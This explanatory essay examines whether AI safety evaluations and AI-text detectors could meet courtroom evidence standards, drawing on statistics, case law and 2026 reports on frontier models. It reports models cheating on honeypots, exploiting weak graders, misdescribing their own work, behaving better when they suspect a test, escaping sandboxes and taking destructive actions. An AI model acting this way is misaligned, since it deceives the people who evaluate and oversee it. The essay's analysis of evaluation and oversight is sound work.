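The standard error of the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is about 0.8 percentage points. The models differ by 0.2 points, a quarter of one standard error, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large in either direction. Testers would need about 120,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points. An expert who ranked Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5 on these figures would be going beyond the data. The fall from 39% is large enough that even 100 runs of each model would put it about seven standard errors from zero.

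Those calculations assume that each run is independent, and evaluations often break this assumption by running a few scenarios many times. Fifty runs of one scenario show quite precisely how a model behaves in that scenario, but they reveal much less about the next one. Statisticians express the overlap as a correlation, ρ, between runs of the same scenario. With *m* runs of each, the total number of runs shrinks to an effective number:

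effective runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 runs made up of 20 scenarios with 50 runs each, the effect is dramatic.

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective runs | Highest rate compatible with a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no overlap) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | about 170 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | about 64 | 4.6% |
| 1 (every repeat gives the same answer) | 20 | 14% |

The Ames firearms study had the same problem, because a few examiners made most of the errors. The solution is to write more scenarios, which takes more work than rerunning the existing ones. An expert should report both the total number of runs and the number of scenarios, and a lawyer who is given only the total should ask how many scenarios there were.

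### AI models as graders

Testers can't read thousands of long transcripts, so they often have another AI model grade them. The grader has its own error rates, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. If *r* is the true rate of bad behaviour, *s* the share of it that the grader catches and *f* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

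If a grader catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, a model that never misbehaves will score 1%. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs will score about 3.7%, and more than a quarter of the flags will be false. A grader that was slightly more likely to flag one model's writing style could easily produce the 0.2-point gap between 3.1% and 3.3%.

Testers can correct for this if they know *s* and *f*, which they can estimate by having people mark a random sample of transcripts. The marked sample serves as a black-box study of the grader, and an expert who relies on the grader's scores should have such a study.

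Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Some of the grader's accusations at first looked like grader errors because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code. A hurried reviewer would have marked those flags as false positives and made the model look better than it was.

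### Does the test measure what its name promises?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. A test of "honesty" has it only if models that score well are more honest, not just better at the kind of question on the test.

Many AI tests have faults that undermine the conclusions drawn from them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring faults in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most of the 445 were not safety evaluations, but some tested vague qualities such as harmlessness.

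The cheating tests on Fable 5.2 are a good example of how a second kind of test can show that a score doesn't measure only what its name suggests. On a set of honeypots, which are environments with a planted opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. But when the researcher peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, it exploited them. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The honeypot score had partly measured how well the model recognised honeypots. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. One ordinary task also can't settle how a model behaves on ordinary tasks.

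The biology trial raises the same question in the other direction. A team's report may score 3 out of 10 because the plan would not work or because the graders marked down a good plan. The only way to find out which is to carry out the plan, which nobody should do for a real weapon.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. PCAST worried similarly about examiners who knew they were in a study. But an examiner works for years on real cases, where others can check the results, while a safety evaluation may be the main evidence about a new model when it is released.

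Anthropic's recent system cards report a lot of evaluation awareness. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning will not find every case. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, verbalized such awareness more than earlier models did.

The November figures for Mythos 5.2 are higher again. Anthropic ran an automated audit, in which software puts the model through many staged situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the results from the system card:

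| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema complains that the card's wording leaves the true frequency unclear, and that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction. The second complaint is the more important one. By the card's own definition, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, but a reader can't tell whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

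UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an even higher figure, using a different measure. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and much weaker than acting on it. The figure also needs to be compared with how often the model has the same thought in ordinary jobs. If it had the thought in 90% of them, it would be a poor judge of when it was being tested, and good behaviour in tests would probably carry over into use. If it almost never had the thought in ordinary jobs, the tests would be much less informative.

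Testers can measure the effect directly by changing only whether they tell the model it is being tested. peralice added one sentence to the start of a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If testers had measured 7% and the rate in real use had been 34%, they would have understated the problem nearly fivefold. However, the honeypot was blatant, and telling a model outright that it is being tested is a stronger cue than most evaluations give.

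A model's awareness that it is being tested also shrinks the useful sample. If 1,000 independent runs showed no bad behaviour, the ceiling on its rate would ordinarily be 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, a sceptic could set them aside, and the other 40 would support a ceiling of about 7%. Testers should therefore report the rate separately for runs in which they found no sign of suspicion. Even that rate may be too low, since a model may suspect a test without leaving any sign that the testers can find.

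When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is still much better evidence than its good behaviour. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, which might suggest that it would not have attacked real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the situation as a simulation. The model again frequently decided that its targets were not real, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in settings where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, particularly since the people in the original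 incident were real.

Newer models behave better in these tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. More runs will not resolve that dispute. The drop in sandbox escapes from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but either cause would produce it. Experiments like peralice's, which vary the cue but not the task, can distinguish between the two.

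Testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted, but that reasoning may be becoming less useful for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The Daubert factors and the analytical gap

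Safety evaluations do well on the first Daubert factor as long as the question is narrow, because anyone with the model and the tasks can run them again. Whether evaluations find dangerous abilities that are present is also testable. The password experiments have begun to test this, but only on planted examples.

Safety evaluations get little peer review. Developers publish system cards when they release their models, without independent referees. Outsiders such as Mowshowitz and cheema criticise the cards in the following days, but they can comment only on what the developer chose to print. Outside evaluators may have more access but less freedom. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. How far an opposing party can inspect the tests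 is a separate problem.

The error rate is low when an expert testifies that an evaluation recorded a dangerous act, and the opposing side can check the record. When the evaluation found no dangerous behavior, the error rate is unknown for the reasons already given, and a judge should not accept the developer's confidence in place of a measured rate.

Each developer mostly sets its own standards, choosing the tasks, number of runs, graders and thresholds. Practice can also change quickly, as when AISI stopped leaving internet access on by default. Written procedures may not match the work done. Anthropic (2026) corrected its Mythos 5 card after finding that the card described a grading change on one engineering benchmark that the company had not yet made when it ran the published tests. The correction is to the company's credit, but Rule 702's requirement of reliable application is meant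 to catch this sort of mistake.

General acceptance, like the error rate, depends on what the evaluation is used to show. Evaluators widely accept that these tests can find dangerous behaviour, but not that passing them shows a model is safe. Even a developer and a government tester that studied the same incident disagreed about what the improvement in later models meant.

An expert must also say which system the testers examined. METR's observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. They rest on access through the API (the interface for outside software) and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos therefore overstates the help an ordinary user could get,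 while a test of Fable could understate what a user might get by defeating the safeguards.

METR's conclusions are a fair model for testimony. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. Its main grounds were strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun (the original speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible), and information from Anthropic's questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. The opinion is usable in court because a lawyer could attack each of METR's grounds, particularly its reliance on one task and on what the company told it.

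*Joiner*'s analytical gap appears when someone uses such results to make a claim about the world. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 shows how this can happen in good faith. Its June card reported that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that its internal activity indicated it knew the actions were wrong. Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as very low. AISI's incident followed in July. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. The tests had found roughly the right kind of behaviour, but Anthropic revised the rating it inferred from them. A court could not have determined which rating was correct from the published results alone.

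Under Rule 702, an expert could tell a jury that Mythos 5 went outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a particular exercise, and that this shows it was capable of doing so. Another could say that teams using a particular version of Mythos 5.2, with tools and 16 hours, produced no plan that graders scored above 3 for feasibility. A judge should exclude an opinion that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, because the expert has no measurement of how often such trials miss that ability.

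### Crash tests and laboratory mice

Developers can reply that courts routinely hear evidence from proxies, such as rodent studies of a chemical's effects on people and crash tests with dummies. *Joiner* did not forbid this; the mouse studies there were excluded because they differed too much from the electrician's case. On this view, a safety evaluation is another proxy, and a judge should ask how closely it matches the real situation.

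The crash-test analogy works well for comparisons and for bad results. Even though both tests are artificial, a car that crushes its dummy at a moderate speed is dangerous, and a model that attacks strangers during an exercise is worrying.

Whether a clean result meets the tests depends on relating it to what could happen outside the evaluation, and evaluators have barely started that work. Crash testers calibrated their dummies against experiments on human cadavers, and investigators can compare a car's test ratings with deaths on the road. In toxicology, regulators commonly divide the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences between people. Nobody has an equivalent factor for a biology trial. If the best report in a trial scores 3 for feasibility, no one knows whether a determined group with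 months to work would reach 4 or 9.

Frequent model releases make the calibration harder. A car stays on the road for years while accident figures build up, but Anthropic went from Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 in November, with another version in between. By the time anyone has compared a model's test results with its record in use, the developer may be selling a different model. Evaluators would have to calibrate the test rather than each model, by showing that its scores had predicted behaviour across several generations of models.

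Unlike a crash dummy, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The closest precedent is the Volkswagen scandal. Until 2015 the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads, and European regulators later made road testing part of the approval process. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas evaluation awareness seems to arise in models without anyone intending it, but in both cases the test results are a misleading guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

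The equivalent of a road test would be evidence from a model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect an evaluation. METR has moved in that direction by referring readers of its Mythos 5.2 tests to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information from Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He uses that figure to argue that Anthropic should have declared that a threshold on AI-driven research had been crossed, which it had not done. Evidence from real use can narrow the gap between test conditions and real conditions, but someone still has to set the threshold in advance.

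## Can the other side check the evidence?

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court explained that peer review matters because a method's flaws are more likely to be found when other scientists examine it. Publication in a journal helps but does not settle whether the method is valid. Cross-examination can also expose flaws in court, but both kinds of scrutiny depend on access. An expert who can't run the software, see the data or read the test questions can give the cross-examining lawyer little help. For many AI detectors and safety evaluations, one company controls all three.

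Dellefave writes that credible peer review of an AI system requires access to its algorithm, parameter weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training data. Vendors rarely offer all three. Courts have faced a similar problem with commercial software that interprets DNA.

### Software for mixed DNA

Ordinary DNA analysis measures the lengths of fragments at a fixed set of places in the genome. One person has at most two lengths at each place, so an analyst can easily compare a clean sample with a suspect's. But a smear on a gun may contain DNA from three or four people whose fragments overlap. If the traces are faint, some fragments fail to register, contamination adds stray ones, and the copying process creates false peaks beside the real ones in the readout.

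TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and its competitor STRmix interpret DNA mixtures by simulation. They try many combinations of genetic profiles that could have produced the mixture and weigh each by how well it fits the measurements. The resulting likelihood ratio is the probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if an unrelated person did instead.

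The program multiplies the ratios from all the places, so small errors can compound. Suppose a poor sample gives a ratio of 1.2 at each of 20 independent places. The combined ratio is about 38, which is evidence against the suspect. If a coding error turned each 1.2 into 0.95, the combined ratio would be about 0.36, which favours the suspect. PCAST noted that TrueAllele and STRmix had reportedly reached different conclusions about a sample in a New York murder case.

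### *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Standard DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the gun were too poor for that method. The TrueAllele software linked him to the gun. The prosecution's expert was Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele.

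Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code. Cybergenetics offered to let their expert view it on a company computer while supervised and filmed, with only handwritten notes allowed. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, replied that he needed to compile and run the code and consult specialists in other fields. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

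In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code must get it under a protective order, along with records of testing, bugs and changes. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant facts of the case.

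The court relied on what happened when other judges ordered similar disclosure. A review of New Jersey's breathalyser had found significant errors in its code. The court also said that analysts had found errors in STRmix that led to misleading results, though STRmix's makers objected to the court's comments.

The most serious example was FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner wrote and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge opened the code, Adams found coding errors and, according to a brief in Pickett's case, discovered that the program did not use the methods tested in its own validation studies. The New Jersey judges called FST unreliable and said it had to be eliminated.

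TrueAllele's supporters pointed to more than 30 validation studies and publications, but Perlin's declaration did not mention that he and other current or former employees had taken part in them. The same brief said that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Other courts had admitted TrueAllele without seeing the code, partly by citing one another. According to Criminal Legal News, the New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards".

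### The case for trade secrets

Cybergenetics had good commercial reasons to refuse to disclose its code, which the appeal judges accepted was a trade secret. Perlin counted at least ten other groups with similar software, and a competitor that obtained the code would save years of engineering. If courts exposed such code routinely, fewer companies might build tools for crime laboratories. Defendants could lose too, because good software can also clear people.

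Perlin also argued that reading the code would add little, because Cybergenetics had published its method and let people test the program online. He estimated that a reader going through ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish its 170,000 lines. His argument has some merit, since PCAST also held that the way to learn a method's accuracy is to test it on known samples. But such tests can miss rare faults. If a bug affects one sample in 10,000, a study of 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of encountering it. A programmer who examines the right part of the code may notice it.

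A protective order addresses most of the commercial concerns about disclosure. Pickett's lawyers proposed one that limited use of the material to his defence, barred experts with an interest in competing software, and exposed violators to civil and criminal penalties. The state's Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. Someone could still leak the code, but courts accept the same risk in commercial lawsuits between competitors.

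The ruling concerned novel DNA software in a criminal case, and the judges relied partly on the defendant's constitutional rights. A student challenging a detector score in a civil suit would have a weaker claim.

### What an expert needs from a detector company

Source code would be less useful for checking a neural-network detector. It shows how the network is arranged, but whether the detector flags a particular essay also depends on learned weights, which nobody can interpret just by reading them. A student's expert would learn more by running the same version on several thousand texts the expert chose. The records that the *Pickett* court listed would also help. Change logs would show whether the version that scored the essay was the one used in the published tests, and internal test results could reveal failures that the company did not publicize.

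Vendors supply many of the accuracy figures for detectors. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, point out that courts often don't know how good or representative a vendor's test data are. A vendor can also mislead by publishing only its best result. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of human-written texts, and its vendor tests it on 20 collections of 100 such texts. There is about a 62% chance that at least one collection will produce no false flags, and the vendor could truthfully publish that result alone. A court needs all 20 results or a test plan fixed in advance.

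Detector companies also have a reason for secrecy that does not apply to DNA software. Anyone with unlimited access to a detector can reword a text until it passes, and anyone with a watermark key may be able to forge the mark. A judge could therefore give a named expert bulk access to the detector under a protective order, and have the expert test a watermark through the company's detector without seeing the key.

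The university is only a customer and does not have the vendor's records, so the student's lawyer would have to subpoena the vendor. A simpler solution is for the judge to exclude the score unless the university arranges access. The vendor could then still choose to keep its records secret. The redrafted Rule 707 supports this approach, since under its note judges should consider whether the opposing party can get access to the system.

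### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers run many safety evaluations on their own models and choose which results to publish. Outside reviewers can find mistakes in these evaluations. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a small survey about model use, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published its original review alongside the updated one so readers could see what had changed.

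Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that reviewers who see only a finished model can miss problems that arise during training or internal use. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had meanwhile sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

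Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The two companies' terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions |
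| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a few models and selected evaluations | One report, on released models only. OpenAI sees it first and may ask for redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | METR publishes independently, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
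| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the models' internal workings | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access.

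Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a restriction that would matter in court. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential to the agreement. The right is a useful safeguard, but it would not tell a jury what the missing evidence was.

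According to METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

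A court would have trouble relying on such a report. METR is more independent than Anthropic, so its word is more credible, but *Kumho Tire* does not require a judge to accept an expert's word alone. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Secrecy had already affected what the public learned from Anthropic's own report in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. After seeing the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already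 have crossed an early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Money can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

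Even a well-paid and independent auditor needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. This is a strong reason to publish evidence as well as verdicts, since other researchers need to see a method to improve it.

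### Test questions that must stay secret

Publishing a safety evaluation can spoil it. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may learn published questions together with their answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of chemistry problems but has memorised the answers to 30% of the published ones. Its score on the published set will be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%

Such a leak makes the model look more capable than it is on a test of ability. It also adds to the problem of evaluation awareness on a test of behaviour, because the model may recognise a scenario it has read.

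Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. The answer key to a test about making a pathogen could serve as instructions for making one.

Held-out tests deal with memorisation by publishing a few sample questions and keeping the rest private. If the model scored 58% on 100 published questions and 40% on 100 equally hard private ones, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence of a leak. The testers could also publish a hash of the private questions before the test, so that a court could later confirm that nobody had changed them. But outside testers often run the questions on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them, so the testers need either a binding promise of deletion or new questions for each model.

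Protective orders work less well for dangerous material than for trade secrets. A court can punish someone who leaks source code and make them compensate its owner, but no penalty can undo the release of instructions for making a weapon. A third party with security clearance is a better choice for such material. American judges can appoint their own experts, and criminal courts already handle classified documents by showing them to lawyers with clearance and giving the jury an approved summary. A biologist with clearance could read a safety evaluation's questions, rerun it and report whether it measured what the developer said it did. Letting each side choose one such expert would be safer than relying on one person's judgment.

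Letting any outsider read the evidence adds some risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but described both incidents as near-misses.

### What should count as peer review

| Arrangement | Does it count towards the peer-review factor? |
|---|---|
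| A vendor's accuracy figure or a developer's system card, with nothing outsiders can check | No |
| An evaluator's report that only the company may read | No |
| Outside researchers run the product on their own samples and publish the results | Yes, for that version and that kind of sample |
| An embedded evaluator chooses its own tests and publishes, noting any redactions | Partly: for conclusions whose evidence readers can see |
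| An embedded evaluator publishes only on subjects the company allows | Only for those subjects |
| An opposing expert tests the system under a protective order | Not as peer review, but it helps the judge to assess reliability |

A judge can look beyond the published version of an evaluator's report. Transluce will give a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public report. If an internal OpenAI model caused damage, the victims' lawyers could ask a court to order disclosure of those complete findings under seal. They could also question under oath the employees whose remarks Apollo was not allowed to publish.

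Under sealed review, an expert who finds a serious fault may be unable to warn anyone outside the case, and another defendant could then face the same faulty software. A judge can reduce that risk with a protective order that lets the expert publish the fault and its effect on results, but not the code or the test questions.

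## What standard applies when a regulator relies on the result?

Rule 702 generally does not bind government agencies, which can act on a detector's score, a redacted audit or a developer's system card without first finding that the method behind it is reliable. Agencies have no jury to mislead, they employ specialists, and they usually have to give reasons that a court can review later. That review is the main check on an agency's evidence, and it is looser than the check at trial.

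### What courts check afterwards

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, lets an agency receive any oral or documentary evidence at a formal hearing except what is irrelevant or repetitive. The agency's findings must rest on "substantial evidence", a less demanding standard than the name suggests.

Social Security hearings work in much the same way, and the leading recent case, the Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), began in one. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker with a damaged spine, hepatitis C and depression, applied for disability benefits, and the agency had to decide whether he could do lighter work. Its expert testified that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters, based on data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and her own surveys. Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys, with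 clients' names removed if necessary. The hearing judge refused to make the expert produce them and relied on her numbers to deny Biestek several years of benefits.

The justices held, six to three, that an expert's refusal to hand over data does not automatically prevent the testimony from being substantial evidence. That standard requires "more than a mere scintilla", or what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. A refusal can still count against an expert, especially one who has no good reason for it. The majority did not decide whether the testimony in Biestek's case met the standard. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought it plainly didn't. He wrote that the Bureau's figures were not specific enough to be the source of the expert's numbers, so for all anyone could tell the expert had made them up.

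In *Kumho Tire*, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a tire expert's testimony because he offered little more than his own word. The agency's expert in *Biestek* also offered little more than her word, but the agency won. Under the reasoning in *Biestek*, an agency could probably rely on a report like METR's redacted one on Anthropic, as long as METR explained its methods and there was a good reason for the redactions.

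*Has the Supreme Court Endorsed the Use of Junk Science* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) warns that *Biestek* could lead agencies to base many important decisions on junk science, but the essay does not recommend applying the courtroom rules in agency hearings. An agency judge who admits bad evidence can still decline to rely on it and must explain the findings, so a reviewing court can apply the *Daubert* criteria to that explanation.

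When an agency writes a rule or makes a decision without a formal hearing, courts usually ask whether its action was "arbitrary and capricious." An agency fails this test if it ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or showed no rational connection between the facts and its choice. The judge in *Newby* applied roughly this test to Adelphi's decision.

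### Deference at the edge of science

Courts are most lenient with predictions that nobody can yet check. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, for use in licensing every nuclear power plant. The Commission assumed that the most dangerous waste would be buried permanently in salt and that none of it would ever escape. It admitted that this was uncertain because water might get in. Its staff estimated some of the risks, such as a meteor big enough to damage the site, which they expected to strike a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years.

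In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the zero-release assumption without dissent. It reasoned that the assumption had a limited purpose and that other entries in the table deliberately overstated the harm, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Commission was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential".

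An expert witness who told a jury that the leakage would be zero would have faced the objection, under *Joiner*, that the analytical gap between the data and the opinion was too great. The Commission survived review largely because it had disclosed the uncertainty and been cautious in the rest of its analysis. An AI regulator could likewise accept a clean safety evaluation as a working assumption, say how often the test could miss a dangerous ability, and assume elsewhere that some users will defeat the model's safeguards.

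This kind of deference assumes that the agency has the relevant expertise. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) argues that courts should check this assumption. It suggests asking whether the decision calls for expertise, whether the agency still employs people who have it, whether the agency consulted them, whether it gave scientific reasons for departing from their advice, and whether it documented the process. The paper was prompted by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which expected to lose more than 3,700 staff, almost 23% of its workforce, in 2025. Courts have little reason to defer to an agency's interpretation of a safety evaluation if the agency can't run one or spot a badly designed one.

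In 2024, the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to federal agencies on what statutes mean. If Congress passed a law on "catastrophic risk" from AI, judges would decide what the phrase covered, but they would give the agency leeway in deciding whether the tests showed such a risk.

### Petitions to correct the science

The Information Quality Act lets outsiders challenge an agency's evidence without going to court. Anyone affected can ask an agency to correct information it has published that lacks quality, objectivity, utility or integrity, and can appeal within the agency if it refuses. Congress passed the act as a short rider to a spending bill for 2001, apparently without most members knowing it was there. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a court-enforceable right to correct information.

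Wagner (2004), in *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act*, points out that early petitions under the Act closely resembled Daubert motions. Petitioners often wanted the agency to withdraw the information altogether, and they commonly complained that nobody could replicate the study. They challenged climate models, research on the weedkiller atrazine, and brochures warning car mechanics about asbestos in brake linings. An AI developer could use the same procedure against a federal agency that published an unflattering evaluation of its model.

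President Trump's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, May 2025) directs federal agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about error, falsifiable, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must also publish the data and models, including source code, behind influential findings, though they may protect confidential business information. A senior appointee at each agency handles alleged violations, following the Information Quality Act's correction procedures.

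Most of that list would suit a Daubert hearing, and AI evaluations would struggle to meet it for familiar reasons. An agency that relied on a redacted audit could satisfy the disclosure rule by citing confidentiality, but it could hardly call the result reproducible. The order also limits "overly precautionary assumptions" to cases where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Much depends on who enforces such standards. The order creates no right that a private party can enforce, and it does not bind states. *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026) argues that the order has in practice weakened the policies that let government scientists work independently.

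### The Workado case

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold an AI-text detector that it advertised as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused it of making a claim it couldn't support. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado claimed this accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The complaint alleged that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing, and Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) says that the training material consisted of academic abstracts and ChatGPT output. In testing, the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI text. As in *Joiner*, there was a gap between the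 material the developer used and the material its customers cared about.

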